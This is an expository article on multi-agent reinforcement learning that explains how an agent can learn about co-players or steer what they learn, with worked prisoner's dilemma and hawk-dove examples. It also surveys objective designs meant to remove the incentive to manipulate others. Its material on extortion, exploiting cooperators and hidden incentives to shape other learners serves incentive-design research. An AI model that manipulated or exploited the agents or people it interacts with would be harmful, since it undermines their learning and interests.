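# Objective designs that let an agent learn about other agents without an incentive to steer them

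## Learning about another learner, and steering it

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and the others are learning at the same time. Examples include self-driving cars from rival manufacturers at a junction and trading programs in the same market. An agent's *co-players* are the other agents, whether or not their interests conflict with its own.

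An agent among learners can gain by finding out how its co-players behave and adapting to them. It can also gain by changing what they learn, so that they later act more in its favor. Researchers call methods for doing this *opponent shaping*, even when the "opponent" is a partner; a plainer word is *steering*. Steering can be welcome, as when an agent returns cooperation for cooperation and a co-player learns to cooperate, but it can also be exploitative. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work in which the best strategy against a co-player that simply keeps adapting is extortion, where the agent gets the co-player to learn to cooperate more and then takes advantage of it. A designer may therefore want an agent that learns about others but has no incentive to steer them, but ordinary training combines the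 gains from both in a single number.

### What a learning agent adjusts and what it holds fixed

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing the network's parameters, written $\theta$. After each action the agent receives a number, its reward. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, usually with *discounting*, which means that a reward $l$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^l$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) sets $\gamma$ to 0.96 in the experiments described below, so a reward 25 steps ahead counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. An *episode* is one complete run of the game. In the simplest arrangement, policies change only between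 episodes.

*Policy gradient* methods update the agent's parameters. The agent estimates which direction in parameter space increases its expected return fastest, and takes a small step in that direction. In practice, it plays a batch of episodes and raises the probability of actions that preceded better returns than usual.

Suppose there are two agents, and let $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ be agent 1's expected return when the two use parameters $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$. A *naive learner* updates like this:

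$$\theta^1_{i+1} = \theta^1_i + \delta \, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1_i, \theta^2_i)$$

The symbol $\delta$ is the step size, and $\nabla_{\theta^1}$ is the derivative with respect to the agent's own parameters, taken with the co-player's parameters held constant. At each step, the naive learner improves its play against the co-player's current parameters. If the co-player then changes, the learner uses the new parameters in its next step.

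A naive learner treats its co-player's policy as fixed, but not the moves that policy generates. If the policy is to retaliate, retaliation is part of $V^1$, and the agent can learn to avoid provoking it. The agent therefore accounts for its effect on the co-player's next action, but not for its effect on the co-player's next policy update.

When the co-player also learns, the environment is non-stationary from each agent's point of view, so the same action in the same situation can later yield a different reward. Weis and colleagues note that standard single-agent algorithms assume stationarity and often fail to find good policies in such settings.

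### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The standard test case is a game small enough to work by hand. Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect, and receive the payoffs below (the agent's first, the co-player's second). Foerster and colleagues used the same payoffs.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

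Defecting earns the agent one point more than cooperating, whatever the co-player does. When the game is played once, its only Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own) is for both to defect. Each then gets −2, but would have got −1 if both had cooperated.

The *iterated* prisoner's dilemma repeats this round many times, so the players can react to earlier moves. The best-known strategy, *tit-for-tat*, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperating gains one point in the current round and loses two in the next, when tit-for-tat copies the defection. The net change is $1 - 2\gamma$, or −0.92 at $\gamma = 0.96$. An agent that gives future rounds enough weight therefore cooperates with tit-for-tat, while one with $\gamma$ below one half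 defects. Two tit-for-tat players average −1 per round.

Self-interested agents can cooperate, but naive learners rarely learn to. If a player remembers only the previous round, its strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners on these probabilities with exact gradients, and over fifty runs the pairs averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the reward for permanent mutual defection. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of a small open language model in the same way, with each treating the other as part of its environment, and these also settled on mutual defection.

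The payoffs explain much of this. A freshly initialised co-player hardly reacts to what the agent does, and against a co-player that does not react, defecting earns one more point per round than cooperating. Both agents follow that gradient and learn to defect, so neither has a reciprocating partner by the time it might have benefited from one.

### Every action is an observation and an intervention

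Write down the co-player's own naive step, with step size $\eta$:

$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta \, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

The agent's parameters $\theta^1$ appear on the right-hand side because the co-player learns from rewards that depend on how the agent played. The agent's policy therefore helps set the direction of the co-player's learning. This influence is enough for steering, so the agent does not have to send a message or change the co-player's code. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that a language-model agent could redirect a naive co-player's learning through game moves alone.

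An agent therefore cannot study a learning co-player without influencing it. An agent might cooperate for a whole episode as a *probe* (an action taken at least partly to see how a co-player responds) to find out whether the co-player will exploit it. If the co-player defects, the agent has its answer. But the probe has also let the co-player receive a reward of 0 per round instead of the −1 it would have received by cooperating, so the co-player's next update makes defection more likely.

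The gain from knowing more about a co-player, with the co-player itself unchanged, is the *value of information*. The gain from changing the co-player, with the agent's knowledge unchanged, is the *value of control*. A neighbouring field has a compact way to separate the two. Performative prediction deals with forecasts that alter what they forecast, such as a platform's guesses about what its customers want. *Performative Prediction* (2023) splits the error of such a forecaster into its error under current conditions and the difference that the forecaster makes by shifting those conditions. Reducing error under current conditions is learning; shifting the conditions to make prediction easier is steering. The distinction, according to *Performative Power* (2022), applies to optimisation objectives in general, so one can write it for an agent with policy $\pi$ and a co-player:

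$$U(\pi, c_\pi) = U(\pi, c_0) + \big( U(\pi, c_\pi) - U(\pi, c_0) \big)$$

Here $U$ is what the agent earns, $c_0$ is the co-player as it would have been without playing against $\pi$, and $c_\pi$ is the co-player as it becomes through playing against $\pi$. The term $U(\pi, c_0)$ rewards the agent for adapting its play to $c_0$, and the bracketed difference rewards it for changing the co-player.

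The algebra is trivial because the same quantity is added and then subtracted, but measuring that quantity is difficult. Once the agent has played, only $c_\pi$ exists, and $c_0$ is a counterfactual that someone has to model. The two gains can also conflict. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on how well a predictor generalises when its predictions change the people it predicts, and its analysis shows a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the worst case, the people in the sample deceptively fulfil the predictions while the wider population negates them. The theorems concern prediction, but by analogy they suggest that an agent in a game may know little about anyone else if it has pushed its regular partner into confirming its model.

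### Influence, incentive, learned behaviour and success

Discussions of steering tend to conflate four things that are distinct in practice: influencing a co-player by accident, having an incentive to influence it, learning to act on that incentive, and succeeding. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) supplies most of the vocabulary for distinguishing them. Its running example is a news recommender that can raise its accuracy either by predicting its readers better or by making them easier to predict.

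Learners often influence each other by accident. Two naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma train each other to defect, which leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated, even though neither one's update contains a term for its effect on the other. A large change in a co-player therefore doesn't prove that another agent was trying to cause it.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance. Its presence depends on the situation and the score, whether or not the agent recognises or acts on it. In this sense, naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma have an incentive to steer. In one experiment by Foerster and colleagues, a naive learner facing another earned −1.99 per round. An agent facing the same kind of co-player earned −1.28 when it used their LOLA rule, which takes account of how the agent's policy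 changes the co-player's next update. The steered co-player also did better, earning −1.54, so the agent's gain did not come at the co-player's expense, though the agent gained more.

A learner can have an incentive without ever learning to act on it. An incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with ample capacity and experience, the learner would learn the incentivised behaviour at better than chance levels, and *hidden* if it would not. The incentive to steer is hidden from the naive learner because every update follows the slope of $V^1$ at a fixed $\theta^2$, however long it trains. Whether an incentive is hidden depends on the whole training set-up, so a hidden incentive can be revealed without changing the reward. Krueger and colleagues took learners that behaved as intended, added an outer loop that copied the better performers and discarded the worse, and in some cases saw the unwanted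 behaviour appear.

A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of small capacity, too little data or bad luck. A trial in which an agent does not steer therefore doesn't show that the incentive is absent, since the agent may not have worked out how to steer. To address this, Krueger and colleagues built environments so simple that any learner to which the incentive was revealed could be expected to act on it.

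Finally, an agent can try to steer and fail. In an experiment by Foerster and colleagues, an agent that anticipated the learning of a LOLA co-player received −1.17 per round, worse than the −1.04 that a plain LOLA agent received in its place. How well steering works depends on how the co-player learns, and the agent may be wrong about that.

### Drawing the incentive

A *causal influence diagram* makes the question of incentive precise. It is a graph without loops, in which nodes are variables and arrows are direct causal influences. Some nodes are decisions, some are utilities (the quantities the agent maximises), and the rest are ordinary features of the world. An arrow from a variable into a decision is an information link, which means the agent sees that variable before it chooses.

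For an agent and one learning co-player, four nodes are enough. Let $Z_0$ be the co-player's learning state before the agent acts, meaning its policy together with whatever its learning algorithm remembers. Let $A$ be the agent's action, $Z_1$ the co-player's learning state afterwards, and $R$ the agent's reward over the whole interaction. The arrows are as follows:

- $Z_0 \to A$: the agent has seen something of how the co-player behaves.
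- $Z_0 \to Z_1$ and $A \to Z_1$: the co-player's new state depends on its old one and on what the agent did.
- $A \to R$: the action has an immediate payoff.
- $Z_0 \to R$ and $Z_1 \to R$: the co-player's behaviour, now and later, affects what the agent earns.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives the criterion for an *instrumental control incentive*, an incentive to influence a variable because doing so raises the agent's utility. A diagram with a single decision admits such an incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to utility. The diagram above admits one on $Z_1$ because it contains the path $A \to Z_1 \to R$. It does not admit one on $Z_0$, the co-player's earlier state. The agent cares about that state but cannot influence it, since no arrow leads to it from the action.

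Under the "if" half of the criterion, a path guarantees an incentive only for *some* choice of numbers. A particular game with a path may still have no incentive, for instance when the co-player's later behaviour is worth the same to the agent whatever the co-player has learned. The absence of a path is the more useful finding, because it rules out the incentive for every choice of numbers.

The graph is based on a counterfactual definition. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if, for every optimal policy, its expected utility can differ when the variable takes the value that a different action would have given it, while the agent's actual action stays the same.

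A prisoner's dilemma with two episodes of one round each illustrates the definition. The co-player cooperates in the first episode, and its learning rule then sets its policy to whatever the agent did. The agent defects in the second episode because no more episodes follow. If the agent cooperates in the first episode, it earns −1 and then 0, for a total of −1. If it defects, it earns 0 and then −2, for a total of −2, so cooperating is optimal. If the agent cooperates but the co-player is given the learning state that defection would have produced, the agent earns −1 and then −2, for a total of −3. Changing only the co-player's learning state changes the agent's total from −1 to −3, so under the definition the agent has an incentive to steer the co-player's learning.

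Removing the incentive to steer can leave both players worse off, as it would have in this game, where the agent cooperated only because of that incentive. If the agent had scored its opening move with the co-player's later state held constant, defection would have scored one point higher than cooperation, and the agent would have defected. Its real total would then have dropped to −2, and the co-player's from −4 to −5.

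An instrumental control incentive is narrower than value of control. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation but has no move that brings one about. The resignation has value of control, but the program has no instrumental control incentive over it, because that incentive covers only what the agent is "both able and willing to control" (*Incentives from a causal perspective*).

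The criterion covers only diagrams with one decision, but a repeated game has many. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, handle this by fixing the agent's later decisions to the policy it expects to follow, which leaves one decision to analyse at a time. The result for each action therefore depends on what the agent expects to do later.

### The design problem

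The designer can use the diagram to check whether an objective has the desired structure. The link $Z_0 \to A$ should remain, so that the agent's choice still depends on what the co-player is like. The route $A \to Z_1 \to R$ should be absent, so that the agent's objective gives it no credit for what the co-player becomes. Carey and colleagues call the part worth keeping a *response incentive*, which exists when every optimal policy must react to changes in a variable. It requires a path from the variable to something the agent observes, and that observation must provide information about utility that the agent's other observations do not. Neither requirement involves an arrow from the action to the co-player's later state, so an agent can have an incentive to respond to a co-player without having one to alter it.

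The design leaves the agent's influence on the co-player out of the objective, but the real co-player still learns from whatever the agent does. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable like the co-player's learning state *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. They warn that an agent with no incentive to influence a delicate state may still affect it systematically as a side effect. Removing the incentive is a sensible protection when deliberate influence is harmful and accidental influence is mostly harmless. It protects much less when accidental influence can easily disrupt the co-player's learning.

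A blunter remedy would be to penalise the agent for any change in the co-player. But this would give the agent an incentive to keep the co-player as it is, which is a problem when the co-player is supposed to be learning. Krueger and colleagues make the same point about human preferences. They distinguish having no incentive to change preferences from having an incentive to preserve them, and argue that the first is often better because people also change their minds for good reasons. Rewarding the agent only for the right changes would avoid this problem, but someone would have to specify what the co-player ought to learn.

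The scheme has trouble with probing, because to find out how a co-player reacts, the agent has to do something for it to react to. That action affects the co-player through the arrow $A \to Z_1$ whether or not the objective counts the consequences. The objective can leave that change unrewarded, but the agent can't get the information without causing it.

Four designs try to remove the incentive to steer a co-player's learning. An *opponent model used only for prediction* is fitted only for accuracy, and the agent plans against its forecast as though the agent's own choices could not change what the co-player learns. A *stop-gradient* keeps the value of the co-player's anticipated update but treats it as a constant when the agent takes derivatives, which removes the term that LOLA adds. A *path-specific objective* scores each action as if the co-player had learned what it would have learned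 under some default action. A *myopic objective* counts reward only up to a near cut-off, often the end of the current step or episode, so any reward from changing the co-player comes too late to count.

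## A worked example of what a probe reveals and what it changes

Suppose an agent plays an iterated prisoner's dilemma against a co-player whose type it does not know. In each round, a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The game has no last round and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, so a constant payoff of $x$ per round is worth $x/(1-0.9) = 10x$. The co-player is equally likely to be either of two types. One always cooperates. The other, which game theorists call *grim*, cooperates until the agent defects, then defects forever. Grim's learning state is a single bit that records whether the agent has ever defected, and the agent cannot reset it.

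Both types cooperate as long as the agent does. An agent that never defects therefore earns 3 per round, or 30 in total, and learns nothing about which type it faces.

The only informative probe is a defection. After defecting once, the agent does best to keep defecting against either type, since that earns 5 rather than 3 against the unconditional cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a grim co-player that has started defecting. The total is 50 against the cooperator and $5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 14$ against the grim co-player, and the average is $0.5 \times 50 + 0.5 \times 14 = 32$.

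If a reliable informant tells the agent the co-player's type before the first round, the agent will defect throughout against the unconditional cooperator and cooperate throughout with grim, which earns $0.5 \times 50 + 0.5 \times 30 = 40$ on average. The informant does not affect the co-player, so the increase of 10, from 30 to 40, is the value of information. The probing agent learns the same fact but averages 32. The difference of 8 comes from the probe's effect on the co-player, because half the time the co-player is grim and the probe lowers the agent's payoff from 30 to 14.

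An agent that is free to probe should pay the informant at most 8, since it can get 32 without the informant. If the chance of an unconditional cooperator is $p$ instead of one half, probing earns $14 + 36p$, which is more than 30 only when $p$ exceeds 4/9. At $p = 0.4$ the agent never probes and so never learns whether it faces an unconditional cooperator, although the informant's report would still be worth 8 to it.

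Much of the damage comes from the fact that grim never forgives a defection. Suppose the other agent may play tit-for-tat instead of grim. The agent defects in the first two rounds, because it sees the response to its first defection only after the second round. From the third round on, it defects against the unconditional cooperator and cooperates with tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat it earns 5, 1 and 0, then 3 per round, for a discounted total of $5 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.729 \times 30 \approx 27.8$. Averaged with the 50 it earns against the unconditional cooperator, that gives 38.9, only 1.1 less than the informed agent's 40.

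The informed agent gains by exploiting the unconditional cooperator, whose total drops from 30 to 0. A design that keeps the value of information but removes the incentive to steer would still allow this exploitation, because it protects a co-player only from deliberate attempts to change it.

### Steering with nothing to learn

In the game of *hawk-dove*, two players contest a resource, and each either fights for it (hawk) or gives way (dove). Hawk earns 4 against dove, dove earns 1 against hawk, and two hawks get 0 each. In this example, the players never both play dove. The agent knows its co-player's exact rule, which is to play hawk until it has faced hawk twice and then play dove forever.

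If the agent plays dove in every round, it earns $10 \times 1 = 10$. If it plays hawk, it earns nothing for two rounds and 4 per round afterwards, which is worth $0.9^2 \times 40 = 32.4$. The agent knew everything about the co-player at the start, so the whole gain of 22.4 comes from changing the co-player's behaviour. The co-player's total drops from 40 to 8.1. An objective that scored each move as if it had not affected the co-player would favour dove, and the agent would earn 10.

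Steering would still be worthwhile here against a much more stubborn co-player. If the co-player yielded only after $n$ fights, the agent would earn $0.9^n \times 40$, which is more than 10 for $n$ up to 13.

### The clairvoyant and the wizard

Decision analysts, who advise on choices under uncertainty, price these two gains separately. *Agent Incentives* traces the value of information to Howard (1966) and the value of control to Shachter (1986) and Matheson (1990). *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2010) describes both as fees. The first, the value of clairvoyance, is the most a decision maker should pay to observe an uncertain quantity before deciding. The value of control is the most they should pay a hypothetical wizard to give that quantity the best possible distribution.

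In the prisoner's dilemma above, the clairvoyant's fee is 8. A wizard who could make the co-player an unconditional cooperator would raise the agent's total from 32 to 50, so his fee could be 18. We can infer little about the agent's behavior from this larger fee, because no move in the game alters the co-player's type. As with the chess opponent's resignation, there is value of control but no instrumental control incentive. In hawk-dove, the agent can achieve most of what the wizard would through its own moves. A wizard who made the co-player play dove from the first round would add only 7.6, raising the total from 32.4 to 40.

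*Agent Incentives* tests whether information about a variable is valuable by adding an arrow from the variable to the decision and checking whether the best attainable utility rises. The test works only for variables that the decision does not affect, because otherwise the new arrow would create a cycle. This restriction matters a good deal when the co-player learns, because an agent can assign a value to knowing the co-player's present state, but not to knowing in advance a later state that depends on the move it is about to choose.

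An agent can, however, assign a value to knowing how its co-player will *respond*. Shachter and Heckerman treat the whole function from causes to effect as an uncertain quantity, which they call a mapping variable. Grim's rule, "defect if the agent has ever defected", is a mapping of this kind. The agent's moves change the rule's output but not the rule itself, so knowledge of the rule has a well-defined value. The same holds for a co-player's learning algorithm, provided the algorithm stays fixed.

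The wizard's fee also assumes that the intervention has no side effects. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate the danger with the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for wealth and receives it through his son's death. Actual moves in a game usually have side effects. For example, when an agent fights to wear its co-player down, it also learns how stubborn the co-player is.

Changing a variable can also ruin it as a source of information. The textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* describes an agent that decides whether to check for smoke and then whether to report a fire. The best policy has an expected utility of −22.6. If the agent instead controls whether there is smoke, without being able to see the fire, the expected utility falls to −23.2, because smoke that the agent produces or suppresses is no longer a sign of fire. Similarly, an agent that had trained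 its co-player to always cooperate could no longer learn anything about the co-player's earlier disposition from that cooperation.

### When the two gains add up

The probe in the prisoner's dilemma reveals the co-player's type, but the agent has no use for this information because it keeps defecting whatever the type is. The table gives the agent's total in four situations. In the top row, the agent avoids any move that would make a grim co-player start defecting. In the bottom row, it defects in the first round.

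| | Type unknown | Type known |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim left unprovoked** | 30 | 40 |
| **Grim provoked in round one** | 32 | 32 |

Information adds 10 in the top row and nothing in the bottom row. The probe's effect on the co-player subtracts 8 if the agent already knows the type, but opening with a defection adds 2 if it does not. How the total change from 30 to 32 splits therefore depends on the order. It splits into +10 and −8 if the agent learns first and the co-player changes second, and into +2 and 0 if the order is reversed. The first order fits the design problem, which concerns what an agent could gain by knowing more about a co-player that it leaves alone.

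The two gains can be added together when neither changes the value of the other. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with one co-player and hawk-dove with another, and the two co-players never meet. The informant's report adds 10 and steering in hawk-dove adds 22.4, so together they add 32.4, whichever is counted first. The gains are rarely this separate in games with a single co-player, because what the agent wants to know about the co-player is usually relevant to how the co-player would react to being changed.

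In some games, information has value only because the agent can steer. Suppose the hawk-dove co-player is equally likely to yield after two fights or never to yield. An agent that plays hawk for three rounds, then switches to dove if the co-player is still fighting in the third, earns 32.4 against the first kind and $0.729 \times 10 = 7.29$ against the second, an average of 19.8. If an informant told it beforehand which kind it faced, it would earn 32.4 or 10, an average of 21.2, so the information is worth about 1.4. The same information is worth nothing to an agent that will play dove regardless, because both kinds of co-player keep playing hawk against dove. Removing the incentive to steer therefore also removes the reason to find out whether steering would work. A designer might welcome that, but then "keep the value of information" cannot cover every fact about the co-player.

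### Why an optimal explorer pursues both

Control engineers faced a related problem. According to WordDisk's *Dual control theory*, Alexander Feldbaum developed the theory in 1960 for controllers that must run a system well using present knowledge while also experimenting with it to run it better later. These two aims can conflict. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the value of future situations, solves the problem in principle, though the computation is often impractical. An engineer who heats a furnace to learn how it responds is also free to steer it, so control engineers did not need to separate the two aims in the objective.

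Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, carried the approach over to games. They list four effects of an action: on the agent's knowledge of the environment, on its knowledge of the other agents' strategies, on its immediate reward, and on the other agents' future behaviour. Their agent keeps a *belief state* $b$, which contains its probabilities for the possible games and strategies, the current state of the game, and as much of the history as it needs to predict the others' moves. For a repeated game with known payoffs, their equations reduce to

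$$Q(a, b) = \sum_{a'} \Pr(a' \mid b)\,\big[\, r(a, a') + \gamma V(b') \,\big], \qquad V(b) = \max_a Q(a, b)$$

where $a$ is the agent's move, $a'$ the co-player's, $r$ the reward, and $b'$ the belief state after the round. $V(b)$ is the most that the agent can expect from $b$ onwards. In moving from $b$ to $b'$ the agent updates its probabilities, which is learning, and adds its own move to the history to which the co-player will react, which is how it steers. Both enter through the single number $V(b')$.

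In the prisoner's dilemma, a first-round defection leads to a belief state worth 30, the average of 50 from the unconditional cooperator and 10 from a grim co-player that now always defects. So $Q(\text{defect}) = 5 + 0.9 \times 30 = 32$. Cooperating postpones the same choice by a round, so $Q(\text{cooperate}) = 3 + 0.9 \times 32 = 31.8$. The agent therefore defects, by a margin of 0.2. The 10 and the −8 do not appear in this calculation, and obtaining them requires solving a second problem in which an informant supplies the answer. The hawk-dove calculation has the same form. Fighting is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 36 = 32.4$ and giving way is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 32.4 \approx 30.2$, though there the belief state changes only in its count of fights.

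Chalkiadakis and Boutilier write that in their scheme "no explicit exploration actions are required". The agent probes when probing raises $Q$ and steers when steering raises $Q$, and one move can do both. This suits a designer who wants only high reward, but a designer who wants to forbid just probing or just steering can't do so by deleting a term, because neither has its own.

### Exploring against co-players that remember

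Only tiny games can be solved exactly, so working systems use approximations, which often leave out one of the effects. For example, the agents that Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested predicted the partner's next move from how often it had made each move in the past, as though it drew its moves from a fixed distribution. An agent with this model cannot predict that its own play will change the partner's behaviour. The general equation includes that effect, but we can learn little from the experiments about how an agent would act if it took the effect into account.

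The experiments do show that exploration can reduce reward. In one game, two partners with identical interests earn 10 each if they agree on either of two good combinations, 2 if they settle on a safe one, and a penalty if they aim at different good ones. Earlier heuristics made an agent keep playing its half of a good combination, partly because persistence would eventually draw the partner towards it, so this exploration was also (benign) steering. With a penalty of −20, agents using those heuristics reached a good combination in almost all of 30 runs, but they incurred so many penalties first that the Bayesian agents earned more discounted reward. With a penalty of −100, Bayesian agents with good prior information about the rewards settled for the safe combination in 22 or 23 of 30 runs.

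A co-player with memory makes exploration riskier, as grim illustrates. *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1997) combined a learned model of the rival with deliberate exploration, and found that exploring could significantly improve results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Carmel and Markovitch (1998; see also *Exploration Strategies for Model-based Learning in Multi-agent Systems*, 1999) then gave the agent a probability distribution over several models of its opponent and scored each action by its long-run contribution to expected utility and to knowledge of the opponent's strategy. This lookahead did better than other ways of exploring. It lets an agent weigh a grim response before provoking one, if grim is among the models it considers.

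Higher reward from exploring does not prove that the agent learned anything useful. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) describes PREDICTOR, a program that models its opponent and sometimes moves at random to improve the model. When two copies play each other without exploring, both always defect and earn 1 per round. When both move entirely at random, they average 2.25 because the random moves break up mutual defection. Any two players moving at random would get the same average, which is the mean of the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, without modelling each other.

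An agent can also stop exploring before it finds the pattern that matters. In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, a Bayesian agent soon learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat and with a more demanding variant, two-tit-for-tat, but never with three-tit-for-tat. Nothing in its objective discouraged cooperation, but the planner had to search an exponentially growing tree of futures before the later rewards justified the early moves.

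### Learning without acting on the co-player

The informant in the first example represents any source of knowledge that doesn't disturb the co-player. The least intrusive source is ordinary play, in which the agent makes no moves just to gain information. In *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025), a player observes its opponent's moves and uses Bayes' rule to infer four probabilities: how likely the opponent is to cooperate after cooperation and after defection in each of two states of a shared resource. The method relies on these probabilities staying constant. If the opponent is learning, the early observations describe a policy it no longer follows.

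The other weakness is coverage, because a player that always cooperates sees only how its co-player responds to cooperation, which does not distinguish grim from the unconditional cooperator. Hidden information leaves further gaps. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) explains that the simple method of counting an opponent's choices at each decision point does not work if the opponent's private information stays hidden after play. For example, when a card player folds without showing a hand, an observer cannot tell which hand was folded.

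An agent can fill some gaps in its knowledge of the co-player from logs of the co-player's games with others, at no risk to the relationship. The logs help only if someone else has defected in those games and the record is recent enough to describe the co-player as it is now. Both limits reduce the log's value in the prisoner's dilemma. If the log has a chance $c$ of containing such a defection, and the agent otherwise probes for itself, the log is worth $8c$, or 2 when the chance is one in four. Suppose instead that the log always indicates a type, but the right one only with probability $q$. An agent that follows it earns $22 + 18q$. At 80% accuracy that is 36.4, so the log is worth 4.4 rather than 8. At 5/9, about 56%, it is worth nothing, because the agent does equally well by defecting from the start.

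A simulated copy seems to avoid both problems, since the agent can defect against the copy as often as it likes and then reset it. An exact copy may be available for software co-players, but it has to include the co-player's memory and learning algorithm as well as its current policy to show how the co-player would change. An exact copy left undisturbed would also provide a baseline for measuring the agent's influence on the original. If the agent has to build the copy from observations, the coverage problem returns. A thousand rounds of mutual cooperation contain no evidence about defection, so the response of a model fitted to them to a simulated defection comes from the modeller's assumptions.

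Practising on a perfect copy of another agent solves only the problem of collateral damage from probing. An agent that practises on a copy of the hawk-dove co-player learns that two fights are enough to steer it. If the agent's objective still counts what happens after the second fight, it will then fight the original twice.

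## Opponent models used only for prediction

An agent can use a model of its co-player to predict the co-player's next action and choose the best reply, or to predict how each of its own possible moves would change the co-player and choose the move that leads to the change it most prefers. A prediction-only design is meant to allow the first use and exclude the second.

### From counting moves to learned embeddings

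The simplest version, *fictitious play*, forecasts the opponent's next move from past move frequencies, as Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's agents did, and picks the reply with the highest expected payoff. Suppose a seeker and a hider each choose 0 or 1, and the seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ. If the hider has chosen 1 in seven of ten rounds, the seeker forecasts 1 with probability 0.7, chooses 1, and expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. This calculation leaves out what the hider will learn from the seeker's choice. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), which tests language models in this game, separates forecasting on a recorded history, which the forecast cannot change, from live play, where the agent's choice affects the opponent's later updates.

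Newer methods also estimate the other agents' policies from the history and then choose a reply to that estimate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) writes the estimate as $\hat{\pi} = m(h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history and $m$ is any function that maps histories to estimates. In deep learning, the estimate is usually an *embedding*, a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from the history.

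Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a system of this kind called LIAM. At each step, an encoder network uses only the agent's own observations and past actions to produce an embedding $z_t$. During training, a decoder network is trained to reconstruct the co-player's current observation and action from $z_t$. The agent's policy takes $z_t$ as input along with the agent's current observation. The decoder isn't needed after training, so the agent can then run without the co-player's data. The reward signal trains the policy but not the encoder, which learns only from reconstruction errors.

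In one test, two agents each had to reach the landmark of their own color, but each could see only the other's color. After ten steps, LIAM's embeddings revealed both the partner's action and the agent's own color with more than 90% accuracy. In one episode, the agent started towards the blue landmark, sent several different messages as probes, watched how its partner reacted, and turned towards the red one, which was its own. Across three environments, LIAM's returns were closer to those of an agent that saw the co-player's data directly than to those of an agent with no explicit model.

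These experiments can't show whether LIAM would steer a co-player that learns, because every co-player used one of ten fixed policies. LIAM's objective also counts reward over the whole episode, so it does not stop the agent from influencing what a partner does during that episode.

### A partner that changes between meetings

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, studied partners that do change. Their agent meets the same partner repeatedly. The partner keeps one strategy $z^i$ throughout interaction $i$, then may switch depending on what happened:

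$$z^{i+1} \sim f(\cdot \mid z^i, \tau^i)$$

Here $\tau^i$ is the agent's record of its own states, actions and rewards in interaction $i$. The encoder reads $\tau^{i-1}$ and outputs a prediction of $z^i$. Since the agent never observes the partner's strategy, the decoder provides an indirect test by using the prediction to forecast the states and rewards of interaction $i$. The policy then acts on the current state and the predicted strategy. Unlike in LIAM, part of the reward-learning loss also trains the encoder, so the embedding is not trained only for prediction.

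Xie and colleagues trained this system with two objectives. The full version, LILI, maximizes discounted reward across all interactions:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^i \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, z^i)\Big]$$

The "no influence" version maximizes only the inner sum, the reward from the current interaction of $H$ steps. The partner's strategy $z^i$ is fixed before that interaction begins, so the agent can gain by predicting the strategy but not by changing it. Any effect on $z^{i+1}$ changes only later rewards, which the objective excludes, so this version depends on a horizon limit as well as on its model.

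The comparison covered four kinds of task.

| Task | Can the agent affect the partner's next strategy? | Are some strategies better for the agent? | Effect of optimizing across interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Mass | Yes | Yes | Higher reward |
| Air hockey | Yes | Yes | Reward of 1.15 instead of 1.0 |
| Driving (two simulators) | Yes | No | None |
| Lunar Lander | No | No | None |

In Point Mass, the agent chases a hidden target on a circle. The target moves 0.2 radians clockwise if the agent ended the last interaction inside the circle, and counterclockwise if it ended outside. The no-influence agent reached the target accurately wherever it was. LILI deliberately stopped short or overshot, which trapped the target near the agent's starting point and shortened the chase. Its final reward was −0.72, compared with −0.54 for an agent told the target's position and −5.05 for one with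 no model of the target.

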